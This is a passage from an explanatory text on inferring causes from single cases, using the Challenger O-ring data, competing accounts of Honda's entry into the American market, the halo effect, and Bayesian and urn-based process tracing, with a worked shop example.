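Without the last column, damage seems to occur at all sorts of temperatures, four times below 65°F and three times above it. The last column shows that all four cold flights had damage, but only 3 of the 19 warmer ones did. (The commission counted 20 warmer flights, but most later analyses leave one out because its boosters were lost at sea.) Every flight on the seven-point graph had damage, so the graph could not show whether damage was more frequent in the cold. At most, it could show whether damaged flights had more damaged rings when it was cold.

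There are 8,855 ways to choose 4 flights out of 23, and in 35 of them all four come from the seven with damage. If temperature had nothing to do with damage, the probability that the four coldest flights would all be damaged ones would be 35 ÷ 8,855, or about 0.004. This overstates the evidence somewhat, because the commission drew the line at 65°F after seeing where the damage fell. Simonoff fitted a statistical model that uses each flight's temperature and needs no dividing line, and obtained a probability of 0.013. In this model, the odds that a ring is damaged fall by about 11 percent with each extra degree.

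Simonoff then removed the October 1985 flight, at 75°F, because it was a clear outlier. Two of its six rings had been damaged, although the model gave each ring only about a 3 percent chance of damage. Without that flight the probability fell to 0.001. Also removing the two damaged flights at 70°F strengthened the relationship further. Statisticians often do this to see how much a result depends on a few unusual points, and here the link with temperature did not depend on them. But dropping the case that fits a pattern worst nearly always makes the pattern look stronger. The figure to rely on is the weaker one, which includes the flight that the engineers' opponents had brought up.

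Predicting what would happen at 31°F meant going 22 degrees below the lowest temperature in the records. Estimates vary with the data and assumptions used, but no reasonable reading of the 23 flights makes 31°F look safe for the rings. *Analysis of the Challenger O-Ring Failure Data* compares two versions of the data that appear in textbooks, and calculates a probability of damage to each ring of 0.82 from one and 0.99 from the other. *Synthetic Priors* (2026) estimates the chance of at least one damaged ring at 99 percent from the flights alone. When it combines the flights with a prior judgement that the chance at 31°F was about 80 percent, the estimate falls to 87 percent, with a range from 62 to 99 percent.

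The earlier flights also included no case in which ring damage had led to disaster, because every shuttle had come back. People who inspect returning warplanes for bullet holes similarly see only the damage that a plane can take and still get home. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) calls this a textbook example of survivorship bias. Shuttle managers had come to treat each safe return with a damaged ring as a sign that some damage was acceptable, and the commission concluded that they had accepted more and more risk apparently because they "got away with it last time". The statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley, whose article Cherry's handout excerpts, later estimated the chance of a catastrophic joint failure to be at least 13 percent at 31°F and about 2 percent at 60°F.

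### Whether the engineers should have known

Accounts differ on whether anyone looked at the seven-point graph that night. Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley write that it played an important part in the discussion. Simonoff says that two Thiokol employees produced the seven-flight table only afterwards, to illustrate the reasoning, and that the charts the company faxed to NASA were even less informative. Simonoff's version fits the testimony better, since the participants remembered arguing about two flights.

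Edward Tufte, who writes about the display of data, blamed the engineers in *Visual Explanations* (1997). He argued that they had the right theory but failed to show the evidence for it, and that nobody would have dared to launch after seeing a graph of damage against temperature for every flight.

Boisjoly and others have answered that the engineers could not have drawn this graph. The engineers knew the temperature of the rings on only two flights, the ones they argued about. In September 1985 Boisjoly had asked for the launch temperatures, along with much other information, and had received none of it. Even air temperatures would not have been enough. On the cold flight of January 1985 the air had warmed to 64°F by launch while the rings were still at 53°F, so somebody would have had to work out the ring temperature separately for each flight.

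They also say that Tufte's graph measures the wrong thing. Tufte gave each flight a score that combined erosion, heating and blow-by. The engineers were most afraid that a cold ring would not seal at all, and for judging that risk the amount and colour of the soot mattered more than the number of damaged rings. Besides the January flight, they relied on a test in which a colleague, Arnie Thompson, squeezed an O-ring between two metal plates and then moved the plates slightly apart, as happens to the joint at ignition. At 100°F the ring kept contact. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F for more than ten minutes. However, the rings had held in four boosters fired on the ground with ring temperatures between 47 and 50°F. The engineers argued that nobody should launch so far outside the range of experience when there was a good reason to think the cold was dangerous, but they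 did not claim to have proved that cold caused blow-by.

This seems a convincing answer to the charge of incompetence, but it also shows how weak the engineers' position was with only two chosen cases. Their only reply to the flight at 75°F was that its soot was lighter. The 16 undamaged flights would have given them a very good reply, because all of them had taken off at 66°F or above. The engineers had asked for those temperatures, which NASA could have supplied. The managers who wanted more data that evening do not seem to have noticed that the temperatures were missing.

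### When it is right to choose by outcome

The commission itself chose its case by the outcome, since successful launches don't lead to inquiries. This was not a flaw, because the commission only had to explain why this shuttle broke up, which is a singular claim. But its inquiry can't show that managers who overrule their engineers usually cause disasters, because there are no commission reports on the occasions when managers did so and nothing happened.

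Choosing examples by their outcome can also support general claims. A commenter on Farrell's post, "dsquared", jokingly objected that medical schools had spent years ignoring all the people who smoked and did not die of lung cancer. The objection has merit, because medical researchers often do start from people who are already ill. In a case-control study, they take a group of people with a disease and a group without it, and compare how many in each were exposed to the suspected cause.

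Suppose half the people in a town of 20,000 smoke, and a disease strikes 100 of the smokers and 10 of the others, so smoking multiplies the risk by ten. An investigator who sees only the 110 patients finds that 91 percent of them smoke. That means little on its own, because smoking might be just as common among healthy people. So the investigator also picks 110 healthy people at random and finds that about 55 of them smoke. The odds of being a smoker are ten to one among the patients and one to one among the healthy people. The ratio of these odds is ten, which is very close to the true increase in risk, and the investigator had to question only 220 people to find it.

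The method works only if the healthy group represents the population that the patients came from. If the investigator found the healthy people in a tobacconist's, smoking would seem harmless or even protective. The study also cannot show how common the disease is, because the investigator decided that half the participants would have it. Nor does the method remove confounders. But it does show that an investigator can start from the outcome, as long as he or she also examines cases with the other outcome. Somebody who started with the seven damaged flights and then looked at the 16 undamaged ones would have found that four of the seven were cold and none of the 16 was.

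Looking only at cases with the outcome is enough to test a claim that something is necessary, meaning that the outcome never occurs without it. If a consultant says that no retailer can reach $10 million in profit without a website, a shop owner can test this by looking for a retailer that did. Retailers that never reached $10 million are irrelevant, whether or not they have websites. One clear exception refutes the claim. Finding no exception is weaker evidence for the claim if most retailers have websites anyway. If 80 percent of all retailers have websites, five successful ones picked at random would all have one about a third of the time, even if websites made no difference. If only 10 percent had them, the same result would come up by chance once in 100,000 tries.

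The flight at 75°F refuted the claim that gas could get past an O-ring only when the ring was cold, but Boisjoly had not made that claim. The engineers had said that cold made blow-by worse and more likely. To judge this, the managers needed to hear about the flights on which nothing had gone wrong.

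## Listing the other explanations that fit the same story

An example that nobody chose for its outcome can still have several explanations, and the first one that comes to mind may fit no better than its opposite. In February 2005 the computer maker Dell topped *Fortune* magazine's list of most admired companies. Two years later its performance was slumping and its founder had removed the chief executive. In *Misunderstanding the Nature of Company Performance*, Rosenzweig (2007) collected commentators' explanations. *Business Week* blamed complacency, and a consultant thought Dell had become reluctant to change. But Dell's managers had known since the late 1990s that their lead would not last, and they had looked for growth in storage, printers and televisions, where their fast manufacturing might also give them an advantage. Somebody could have found a fault to explain the slump whatever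 Dell had done before it. Rosenzweig says there might have been grounds for calling the managers complacent if they had never tried to expand, and that the press would have accused them of arrogance if they had gone into software or consulting and failed.

The remedy is to write down the rival explanations before settling on one. Honda's entry into the American motorcycle market is a good case to practise on, because management writers have disagreed about it for decades.

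### Honda's first years in America

Honda opened its American sales office in 1959. Over the next fifteen years, Japanese firms came to dominate the market. In medium-sized and large motorcycles, the British share of North American sales fell from 11 percent in 1968 to 1 percent in 1974, when Honda alone had 43 percent. The British government asked Boston Consulting Group what the British industry could do, and the firm responded with *Strategy alternatives for the British motorcycle industry* (1975).

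*Learning from Japan?* (Mair, 1999) summarises the consultants' reasoning. Large volumes let Honda use specialised machinery and gain experience, which lowered its costs. Lower costs allowed lower prices, which won Honda a larger share of the market and raised its volumes again. Honda had built up these volumes in the 1950s by selling small motorcycles in Japan, and the resulting cost advantage was its "springboard" into other countries.

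Richard Pascale, a management scholar, went to Tokyo to interview the managers who had set up Honda's American business. According to his 1984 account, they had no definite plan, and Japanese currency controls left them short of money. They first stocked equal numbers of the Super Cub, a 50cc motorcycle that was selling very well in Japan, and three larger models. They expected the larger models to do best, but those broke down. Meanwhile, retailers from outside the motorcycle trade had asked to sell the Super Cub, and its sales rose sharply in the early 1960s. The famous slogan "You meet the nicest people on a Honda" did not appear until 1963, when sales were already rising rapidly. Pascale concluded that Honda had succeeded by reacting quickly to surprises.

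| | Boston Consulting Group (BCG) | Pascale |
|---|---|---|
| Years mainly covered | Late 1960s to 1974 | 1958 to the early 1960s |
| Outcome explained | Japanese makers displace British ones | Honda finds its first American customers |
| What the explanation predicts | Costs and prices fall as total output grows, and Honda accepts early losses to gain customers | Early mistakes, then a change of course once the first sales come in |

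Both sides accept that Honda was already making small motorcycles in enormous numbers in Japan, and that the Super Cub was cheap, easy to ride and popular with Americans. Both accounts depend on these facts, so the facts can't show which account is right.

A firm can enter a market by accident and then keep it by making things cheaply, so both accounts could be right. Mair points out that the BCG report has only two short passages on the years Pascale describes. Pascale quoted one of them, then quoted at much greater length a Harvard Business School case study that was based on the report but added a lot of detail and a triumphant tone. A good deal of the clever master plan that Pascale set out to refute came from this case study.

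Pascale's story has changed in the retelling too. In the economist John Kay's version, Honda's managers were disappointed by the large machines and then imported some Super Cubs for getting around Los Angeles, which passers-by began to ask about. In Pascale's original, Super Cubs made up a quarter of the first stock, which makes their success less of an accident. Kay thinks only the naive will believe either account.

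Mair, drawing mostly on Tetsuo Sakiya's history of the company, adds that Takeo Fujisawa, who ran Honda's business side, intended the Super Cub to be an important product in America from the outset. Honda had also been selling small motorcycles through Japanese bicycle shops since 1952, so the managers in California were repeating something that had worked at home. If this is correct, they had less to learn than Pascale thought. But Sakiya, like Pascale's interviewees, was describing Fujisawa's intentions long after everyone knew the outcome.

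The lesson also depends on where the story stops. In 1966 American sales fell from an average of 20,000 motorcycles a month to 8,000, and at one point to 2,000, leaving Honda with a surplus of 300,000 machines. Sales later recovered because of the larger models. A reader who stops in 1965 will conclude that the managers were wrong to expect large motorcycles to sell, while one who reads on to 1970 may decide that they were right but too early.

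### Seven theories and one company

Mair examines seven theoretical positions that writers have used Honda to support. Besides those of BCG and Pascale, these are the positions of the management scholars James Brian Quinn and Henry Mintzberg, Gary Hamel and C. K. Prahalad, and two later groups of writers associated with BCG (Abegglen and Stalk, then Stalk, Evans and Shulman).

| Writers | Why Honda succeeded | Mair's objection |
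|---|---|---|
| BCG | High volumes lowered costs and prices | It had no figures for Honda's costs |
| Pascale | Managers learned from surprises | They were largely repeating what had worked in Japan |
| Quinn | Inventive individuals had great freedom | He ignores the production and management systems that made this freedom workable |
| Mintzberg | Learning came before planning | He exaggerates Pascale's argument |
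| Abegglen and Stalk | Honda borrowed heavily and outgrew its rivals | They leave out the Super Cub |
| Stalk, Evans and Shulman | Honda was good at managing dealers and developing products | They are partly right, but BCG keeps re-explaining Honda by its latest theory |
| Hamel and Prahalad | Honda reused its superior engine technology in many products | Other makers with distinctive engines did much worse |

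Some of these explanations conflict. Hamel and Prahalad said that few customers chose a Honda because of its dealers, while Stalk, Evans and Shulman treated skill with dealers as one of the company's main strengths. Yet each theory seemed to fit, because its writers began with Honda's success and looked for the part of the company that matched their theory. According to Mair, all seven also left out Honda's crises, and there were at least four between 1954 and the early 1990s.

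Mair himself thinks Honda is unusually good at combining things that other firms treat as alternatives, such as planning and learning. To support this, Mair arranges the events of 1950 to 1965 in a single timeline that includes stretching targets, studying the market, managing dealers and learning from mistakes. The timeline shows that the theories are compatible, but it doesn't show that each describes a real cause. An account with room for every theory would also be very hard to refute.

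### Consultants and historians

In 1996 several of these writers argued about Honda in the *California Management Review*. Mintzberg accused BCG of inferring from Honda's results how it had formed its strategy, and so of teaching managers that clever analysis in an office could produce a good one. Michael Goold, who had helped write BCG's report, answered that it was meant to help managers in a nearly bankrupt industry, who needed to know which strategies might still work and could not afford to try out new models and see which ones sold. Richard Rumelt put Honda's advantage down to a better product. Goold doubted that the British firms had the technology to make one, though he admitted that BCG had not found a workable answer either.

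The report did influence a government decision. Hansard (1975), the record of debates in Parliament, shows that the day after the report came out, the government refused a request for more money from the motorcycle maker NVT. Lord Aberdare remarked that much of the government's statement depended on BCG's work.

Goold's defence is partly right. Ministers deciding whether to finance a motorcycle maker do not need to know who at Honda first thought of selling Super Cubs to Americans, but they do need to know whether high volumes allowed Honda to charge so little, which is a causal claim about the past. BCG had no figures for Honda's costs, so it used falling prices as a guide. But BCG also believed that Honda had accepted losses in Britain to gain customers, and a firm's prices are a poor guide to its costs while it is selling at a loss. Prices that keep falling for many years are better evidence,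 since no firm can lose money for ever. So BCG could be wrong about 1959 and still give sound advice in 1975, but the advice rested on indirect evidence.

Neither side has convinced everyone. In an April 2025 interview, Mintzberg still called the Harvard case's picture of Honda "a complete fallacy" (Puyt and Antoniou, 2026, in *Perspectives in Strategy*).

### Five kinds of rival

Most alternatives to a causal explanation fall into five kinds, and anyone who has only one example should try to write down at least one of each.

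The simplest alternative explanation is chance. Honda shipped four models to California. If each had a one in four chance of becoming popular, there was about a 68 percent chance (1 − 0.75<sup>4</sup>) that at least one would. Whichever model succeeded would have looked like the obvious choice afterwards.

Another possible explanation is reverse causation. BCG thought that high volumes had lowered Honda's costs. According to Mair, Honda first cut costs in the later 1950s without making more motorcycles, which allowed it to lower prices, and the extra sales then cut costs further. Mintzberg overlooked a similar possibility when he cited the decline of the British industry after 1975 as evidence against BCG's approach. The industry was already declining, which was why the government had called in consultants. The same question arises about contented employees and profitable firms. HR Reporter's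 *Does success breed engaged employees or do engaged staff lead to success?* describes a study that followed 35 companies for eight years and found that good performance led to satisfied employees more often than the reverse.

There may also be a confounder. Abegglen and Stalk explained Honda's growth in Japan by its willingness to borrow and build. But the Super Cub's success allowed Honda to build its huge new factory at Suzuka, so a popular product may have caused both the building and the growth. Honda had followed much the same high-investment strategy in the early 1950s without a competitive product, and it came close to disaster in 1954.

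A second cause may have been at work at the same time, without influencing the first. In the early 1980s Yamaha tried to overtake Honda in the Japanese motorcycle market. Honda fought back, and within eighteen months its share had risen from 38 to 43 percent while Yamaha's had fallen from 37 to 23 percent. Abegglen and Stalk reported that Honda had cut prices massively, spent heavily on promotion, filled its dealers' shops with stock and launched many new models. A later BCG book put most of the emphasis on the new models. Other writers then mentioned only the new models, and one asserted that Honda had not cut its prices. All four actions may have helped, and we can't tell from the market shares alone how much each contributed. At Alder, the shop owner should ask what else changed in the same year as the salaries.

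### When success colours the description

The fifth kind of rival explanation is easy to miss because it concerns the evidence itself. People who know how a story ended may describe its beginning differently. This is a case of the halo effect, the tendency to judge particular traits by an overall impression, which the psychologist Edward Thorndike identified and named in 1920. A company's profits are easy to measure, but its culture, leadership and teamwork are not, so observers who know the profits tend to infer the rest from them.

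The organisational researcher Barry Staw tested this in an experiment published in 1975. Groups of students worked for half an hour on a task, which Jason Collins describes in *Assessing business performance* as projecting sales and earnings from financial data. Staw then told some groups, chosen at random, that they had done well and the others that they had done badly. The groups had done about equally well, but students who heard good news described their groups as more cohesive, more motivated, better at communicating and more open to change. Because the feedback was random, real differences in teamwork could not easily explain the pattern.

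This is a problem for any study that asks people about their team or firm when they already know how well it has done. Such a study can find that cohesive groups perform better even if cohesion makes no difference. One might object that Staw's students barely knew each other and had little except the feedback to go on. *The Attribution Process and Organization Research* (McElroy, 1979) reports that Downey, Chacko and McElroy repeated the experiment and included some groups that had worked together before, whose members were influenced by the feedback just as much. That answers part of the objection, though students with some shared history are still very different from people who have worked at a company for twenty years.

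Rosenzweig argues that the halo effect spoiled some of the best-known business books. *In Search of Excellence* (1982) used press reports, interviews and archives to identify eight practices shared by 43 outstanding American companies. Over the next five years, only a third of these companies grew faster than the stock market. Profitability rose at 5 of the 35 companies for which Rosenzweig had data and fell at the other 30. *Built to Last*, which did include comparison companies, drew on more than 100 books and 3,000 documents. In the five years after the study, 5 of its 18 outstanding companies became more profitable, 11 became less so and one stayed the same.

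These declines are weak evidence of a halo. Companies picked at their peak tend to fall back whatever made them successful. Rosenzweig accepts this, but he thinks these companies fell too steeply for the books to have found the real causes of lasting success. His criticism of the sources is more convincing. Suppose that half of all firms have good teamwork and that it has no effect on profit. Journalists praise the teamwork at 80 percent of firms with rising profits and 30 percent of firms with falling profits, however well the staff actually work together. A researcher who relies on these articles will see a difference in teamwork that doesn't exist. Adding comparison companies or reading about more firms won't remove it.

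Honda may also have benefited from a halo effect. In 1994 Hamel and Prahalad praised its NSX sports car as a triumph of foresight. Mair found that production of the car had fallen from 35 a day in 1991 to 5 a day in 1992 and never recovered.

The best protection is evidence recorded before the outcome was known, or evidence from someone who did not know it. At Alder, sales slips with two names on them would be much better evidence that salaried staff began to share their customers than the manager's recollection after seeing the annual profit.

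### A fact that one explanation forbids

Most of the facts in the original story can't help the shop owner choose between the explanations on the list, because every explanation was listed for fitting them. The owner should therefore take the explanations two at a time and name a fact that one predicts and the other rules out or makes very unlikely. It is best to name the fact before looking for it, while it is still hard to adjust the explanations to suit the answer.

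American sales of small Hondas were rising rapidly before the "nicest people" slogan appeared in 1963, so the campaign did not start the boom, though it may have helped later. The early rise fits another explanation, that Americans wanted the Super Cub because it was cheap and easy to ride.

Mair proposes a similar test for Hamel and Prahalad, who used Honda to show how a small company with superior technology can break into a market that large ones dominate. If they were right, Honda should have gained ground on Toyota in Japan. Honda's share of the Japanese vehicle market was 9 percent in both 1970 and 1990, while Toyota's rose from 27 to 32 percent. Perhaps Honda did not gain ground because Toyota was a tougher opponent than General Motors, but the theory would then apply only to companies with weaker opponents.

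If nobody can name a fact that would contradict an explanation, its good fit is very little evidence for it. Anyone who blames Dell's decline on complacency should be able to describe what Dell would have done if it had not been complacent, and then check whether the company did those things.

Settling the dispute over Honda's plans also requires a fact of this kind. If nobody at Honda expected Americans to buy the Super Cub, no letter or budget from before the first shipment should show Fujisawa counting on large American sales. If Sakiya is right about Fujisawa's intentions, such a document might well exist.

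## Testing the explanations with evidence from inside the case

A search for Fujisawa's letters would be a small example of process tracing, the testing of explanations of one case against detailed evidence about the steps between cause and outcome. Political scientists use it to explain wars and laws, and evaluators use it to find out whether a programme helped. The evidence can be an email, an interview, a date or a statistic, as long as it is more likely under some explanations than under others.

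### How evaluators trace a process

*Process-Tracing Methods in Program Evaluation* (Beach and Raimondo, 2025) explains the procedure using a real evaluation at the World Bank. The Bank had written a report on the development of an unnamed middle-income country. The evaluators wanted to know whether the Bank's ideas had influenced the government's reforms.

The evaluators began with a timeline of protests, speeches, reports and decisions. Then they looked for obstacles that might have stopped the Bank's ideas from having any effect. For instance, the country's leaders had not recognised that its development model was in trouble, and they were sensitive about outside interference. For each obstacle, the evaluators worked out a chain of actions that could have overcome it and explained why each action would lead to the next. In one chain, Bank officials asked important national officials for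 comments while drafting the report. The national officials felt the Bank was listening, came to think of the ideas as their own, and argued for them within the government.

Next, the evaluators asked what traces each step would have left. If the Bank's ideas shaped the reforms, its report and the government's final document should overlap somewhere. Beach and Raimondo call this "need to find" evidence, because a complete lack of overlap would count heavily against the claim. But some overlap would prove little, because a think tank in the country had reached similar conclusions. The evaluators would "love to find" wording peculiar to the Bank's report in the government's document, because two groups are unlikely to choose the same words by coincidence.

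When evaluators don't find the traces they expected, they revise the chain, and must then list the traces the new chain would leave and look for those. In this evaluation, the team first treated the Bank's talks with officials and its talks with the think tank as rival explanations, but interviews convinced it that the two sets of talks had worked together. The team never managed to interview the national officials, who knew best whether the Bank had changed their minds, so it needed other evidence for that step.

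### Four tests and a racehorse

In 1997 the political scientist Stephen Van Evera named four kinds of test that evidence can provide. Collier's *Understanding Process Tracing* (2011) illustrates them with the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze". A racehorse disappears, and its trainer, John Straker, dies from a blow to the head. The obvious suspect is Fitzroy Simpson, a stranger who had been lurking around the stable looking for racing tips.

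A straw-in-the-wind test shifts confidence a little either way. Straker was carrying a bill for expensive women's clothing that his wife knew nothing about. He may therefore have been short of money and tempted to fix a race, but many people with secret bills would never harm a horse.

An explanation has to pass a hoop test to survive, but passing does not prove it. On the night of the disappearance, somebody drugged the stable boy with opium hidden in curried mutton. Only a member of Straker's household could have added the curry, so the theory that Simpson did it fails the test.

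Passing a smoking-gun test strongly supports an explanation, while failing one weakens it only slightly. Straker had an unusual surgical knife with him, which is hard to explain unless he meant to injure the horse. If he had not been carrying one, he might still have planned to injure the horse another way.

A doubly decisive test confirms one explanation and eliminates the rest. A single piece of evidence rarely does this, but several together sometimes can. The curry rules out Simpson, and Straker could not have shattered his own skull. The remaining explanation is that the horse kicked him when he tried to cut it.

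The same clue can fall into more than one category. Collier treats the knife as a smoking gun if such knives are extremely unusual and as a straw in the wind if they are only somewhat unusual. Likelihood ratios avoid this problem by replacing the categories with a scale. The table gives an example of each test and shows how it would affect somebody who was initially 20 percent confident in a claim.

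| Test | Probability of the evidence if the claim is true | Probability if it is false | Ratio if found | Ratio if missing | Confidence if found | Confidence if missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.67 | 27% | 14% |
| Hoop | 0.95 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 32% | 2% |
| Smoking gun | 0.3 | 0.02 | 15 | 0.71 | 79% | 15% |
| Doubly decisive | 0.95 | 0.02 | 47.5 | 0.05 | 92% | 1% |

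The two middle rows might apply to Alder as follows. The claim is that salaries raised profit by getting staff to share their customers. Suppose for now that there is only one rival explanation, that the new houses brought in more customers and the staff went on working as before. A confidence of 20 percent means odds of one to four, or 0.25.

The owner first checks whether a larger share of visitors bought something after pay changed. If the claim is true, the probability of finding an increase is 0.95, and it is below 1 only because the shop's door counter might be faulty. If the rival is true, the probability is 0.5, because the share goes up in about half of all years. Finding an increase therefore multiplies the odds of the claim by 0.95 ÷ 0.5, or 1.9, which gives odds of 0.475, or a probability of 32 percent. Finding no increase multiplies the odds by 0.05 ÷ 0.5, or 0.1, and the owner's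 confidence falls to about 2 percent.

Then, starting again from 20 percent confidence, the owner checks whether the slips for most of the extra sales carry two salespeople's initials. Busy staff often forget to record that they have handed over a customer, so the probability of finding this is only 0.3 even if the claim is true. It is 0.02 if staff were still working alone. Finding the initials multiplies the odds by 15, from 0.25 to 3.75, which raises confidence to 79 percent. Not finding them multiplies the odds by 0.7 ÷ 0.98, which lowers confidence only to 15 percent.

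The initials are strong evidence because they would be much more surprising under the rival explanation, even though the claim did not lead the owner to expect them. The table also shows that if finding evidence such as the initials would raise confidence in a claim, failing to find it after a proper search must lower that confidence, at least slightly.

### Where the probabilities come from

The owner can check the 0.5 against the shop's records from earlier years. The 0.02 is a guess, and it affects the result a good deal. If it should have been 0.1, the ratio is 3 instead of 15, and finding the initials raises confidence to 43 percent instead of 79 percent.

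Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, hold that two rational people with the same information should assign the same probabilities. They admit that this is an ideal, and that the numbers in such research involve "a substantial dose of arbitrariness". For the starting probabilities, they suggest treating all the explanations as equally likely, trying several starting points, or reporting only the likelihood ratio and letting readers supply their own. A ratio of 15 would raise a sceptic's probability from 5 to 44 percent and an undecided reader's from 50 to 94 percent.

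They also warn against asking how probable the evidence is if a claim is simply "false", since a claim can be false in many ways. Suppose the police find suspect A's glove at the scene of a murder. The glove would be very surprising if a total stranger committed the murder, but quite likely if A's bitter ex-spouse did it and framed A.

The Alder case has a rival explanation like the ex-spouse. Perhaps the new houses brought in the customers, and the staff did start handing them over to one another, but those customers would have bought something anyway. This explanation makes the initials just as likely as the owner's claim does. Suppose the owner starts by giving it a probability of 10 percent, leaving 70 percent for the houses without any sharing and 20 percent for the salaries. After finding the initials, the owner should be only 58 percent confident in the salaries and 29 percent confident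 in the new rival.

Macartan Humphreys and Alan Jacobs instead sort cases by how each would have turned out with and without the supposed cause. Collier credits their 2015 work with turning Van Evera's categories into a scale. If a shop's profit rose after it introduced salaries, either the salaries made the difference or profit would have risen anyway, and the evidence helps to tell which. This links the clues directly to the hidden column in the table of retailers. Fairfield and Charman think this approach is more complicated than necessary for explaining one case, because the case types carry no information about the mechanism.

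### When two clues are really one

Multiplying likelihood ratios is safe only if each new ratio takes the earlier evidence into account. Suppose a salesperson at Alder tells the owner that sharing customers raised sales. The probability that the salesperson would say this is 0.6 if it is true and 0.2 if it isn't, so the ratio is 3. A second salesperson says the same. Multiplying 3 by 3 would raise the owner's confidence in the claim from 20 percent to 69 percent.

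But the two have lunch together every day. If the second would have repeated whatever the first said, the second statement has a ratio of 1, and the owner's estimate should stay at 43 percent. Multiplying the ratios of ten colleagues who share one opinion would give 59,049, when the correct figure is still 3. Beach and Raimondo give the same warning about two colleagues in an organisation who describe events similarly. They may be independent witnesses, or they may have agreed on their answers beforehand.

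The remedy is to ask how probable the second statement is once the first is known. Answering that usually means finding out who talked to whom. A door counter and a salesperson are much less likely to share an error than two salespeople.

### Causes that both matter

Zaks (2021, *Updating Bayesian(s)*) criticises advocates of this method for giving too little guidance on how to apply it and for neglecting what happens when it goes wrong and nobody notices. Zaks also objects that the method requires explanations that exclude one another, whereas researchers often mean only that their favoured cause mattered too. For example, salaries and new houses could both have raised Alder's profit.

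Fairfield, Charman and the political scientist Andrew Bennett reply in *Understanding Bayesianism* that researchers should make such claims more precise. A murder might have three possible explanations: Adam did it alone, Bertrand did it alone, or Bertrand lured the victim to a place where Adam was waiting. Adam appears in two of these, but only one of the three can be true. The owner could likewise distinguish "nearly all salaries", "about half each" and "nearly all houses".

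The reply is logically correct, but it makes the practical problem worse, because each new explanation needs its own guess about every piece of evidence. *Explicit Bayesian Analysis in Qualitative Case Research*, an appendix to Fairfield and Charman's article, provides a worked example by applying the method to a published study of taxes on economic elites. Few people will want to put that much effort into analyzing a story in a trade magazine.

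Fairfield and Charman suggest, more modestly, using the numbers to find where people disagree. Two people arguing about Alder may discover that they agree about everything except the 0.02. They can then ask how often the staff initialled each other's slips before pay changed. Bennett (2022), in *A Seminal Achievement*, reports a similar remark from Humphreys, that the analysis reveals judgements researchers had to make anyway.

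### An urn instead of a prior

López and Bowers propose a method that requires fewer numbers from the researcher. Suppose two interviews both favour the researcher's explanation over a rival. López and Bowers want to know how often this would happen if the rival were correct.

López and Bowers imagine an urn that contains the evidence the researcher might have found. Two of the pieces are the interviews. The others, which nobody has seen, fit the rival explanation. López and Bowers assume that if the rival is correct, the pieces that fit it must outnumber the ones that don't. At least three pieces must then fit it, so the smallest possible urn holds five.

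Drawing two pieces blindly from five can produce any of ten pairs, and only one of them consists of the two interviews, so the probability of drawing that pair is 1 ÷ 10, or 0.10. The probability falls if the urn holds more rival pieces, to 1 in 66 with ten and 1 in 5,151 with a hundred. So 0.10 is the highest value possible while most of the pieces in the urn favour the rival, and López and Bowers report it as an upper bound, p ≤ 0.10.

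In general, if a researcher has *n* pieces of evidence and *k* of them support the explanation, the urn holds *k* supporting pieces and *k* + 1 rival ones. The bound is

C(*k* + 1, *n* − *k*) ÷ C(2*k* + 1, *n*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. With two interviews this is C(3, 0) ÷ C(5, 2), or 1 ÷ 10. The result is a p-value, like the 1 in 70 for Muriel Bristol's tea. It describes how often the evidence would look this good if the rival were right, so it does not mean that the rival has a 10 percent chance of being right.

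### Why Uruguay began to enforce its rules

López and Bowers apply the method to Cecilia Rossel and colleagues' study of a welfare policy in Uruguay. In 2005 the left-wing Frente Amplio government introduced cash payments for poor families. The law required the families to send their children to school and attend health checks, but officials mostly ignored these conditions. In 2013, with the same party in power, the government suddenly began to enforce them.

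Rossel and colleagues think the party was trying to win back better-off voters who resented the payments. The main rival is that officials had learned that enforcement improved children's education and health. López and Bowers list eight observations, and judge that seven favour the electoral explanation:

- Polls showed the party losing support among better-off voters.
- Newspaper opinion pieces called for enforcement, but none came from commentators who usually supported the party.
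- Officials cited pressure from the public and the opposition.
- President Mujica acknowledged pressure from the middle class.
- Party officials had all defended the relaxed approach until the change.
- The government held press conferences to publicise enforcement.
- Policy briefings had told officials that the benefits did not depend on whether families knew about the conditions.

The eighth observation, that opposition leaders campaigned against the relaxed approach, fits both explanations, so the urn holds seven supporting pieces and eight rival ones. The bound is 8 ÷ 6,435, or about 0.001.

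This assumes that a researcher is equally likely to find any piece in the urn. López and Bowers know this is unrealistic, so they calculate how wrong the assumption would have to be to change the conclusion. The odds of finding supporting evidence would have to be 4.2 times the odds of finding rival evidence for the bound to reach 0.05, and 6.3 times for it to reach 0.10. They conclude that the result is not very sensitive to this kind of bias.

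That seems too optimistic. Researchers who suspect electoral pressure will look for it in polls, speeches and newspapers, which anybody can read. Evidence that officials had quietly learned something would be in memos that may never have reached an archive. A fourfold difference is easy to imagine. The bound also depends on how the researchers count and classify the observations, as these variations on the Uruguay result show.

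| Assumption | Upper bound on p |
|---|---|
| As López and Bowers have it | 0.001 |
| The press conferences fit both explanations | 0.016 |
| The seven supporting observations amount to only three independent ones | 0.11 |
| The odds of finding supporting evidence are ten times as high | 0.19 |

The second row is plausible, because governments hold press conferences about most policies they are proud of. The third is also plausible, because the president and the officials may have been repeating an agreed line. The basic method also ignores how strong each observation is. Any three observations in favour and none against give a bound of 1 ÷ 35, or about 0.03, whether they are signed confessions or rumours. López and Bowers allow researchers to give some observations extra weight, but choosing the weights requires the guesswork that the urn was meant to avoid.

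The policy briefings are more persuasive than the p-value. If officials had learned that enforcement worked, their briefings should show it, but the ones the researchers found suggested the opposite. This rival explanation therefore comes close to failing a hoop test. It could still be right if other briefings supported it, and readers can judge how likely that is without using an urn model.

### Kinds of evidence for a single cause

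It helps to know what to look for before counting anything. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright lists five kinds of evidence that one particular event caused another. She illustrates them with a person who swallows poison, takes an emetic (a drug that causes vomiting) and survives. The third column gives what the owner might look for at Alder.

| Kind of evidence | Did the emetic save the patient? | Did salaries raise Alder's profit? |
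|---|---|---|
| Character of the effect: its timing, size and form are what this cause would produce | The patient had only the symptoms that the remaining poison would cause | Sales per visitor rose soon after pay changed, mostly in departments that need expert advice |
| Side effects of the cause at work | The vomit contained a lot of poison | Staff stopped complaining that colleagues had stolen their customers |
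| Support factors, the conditions that the cause needs in order to work | The patient took the emetic before absorbing too much poison | Several salespeople with different expertise worked at the same time |
| Intermediate steps | The patient vomited | Two sets of initials appeared on many sales slips |
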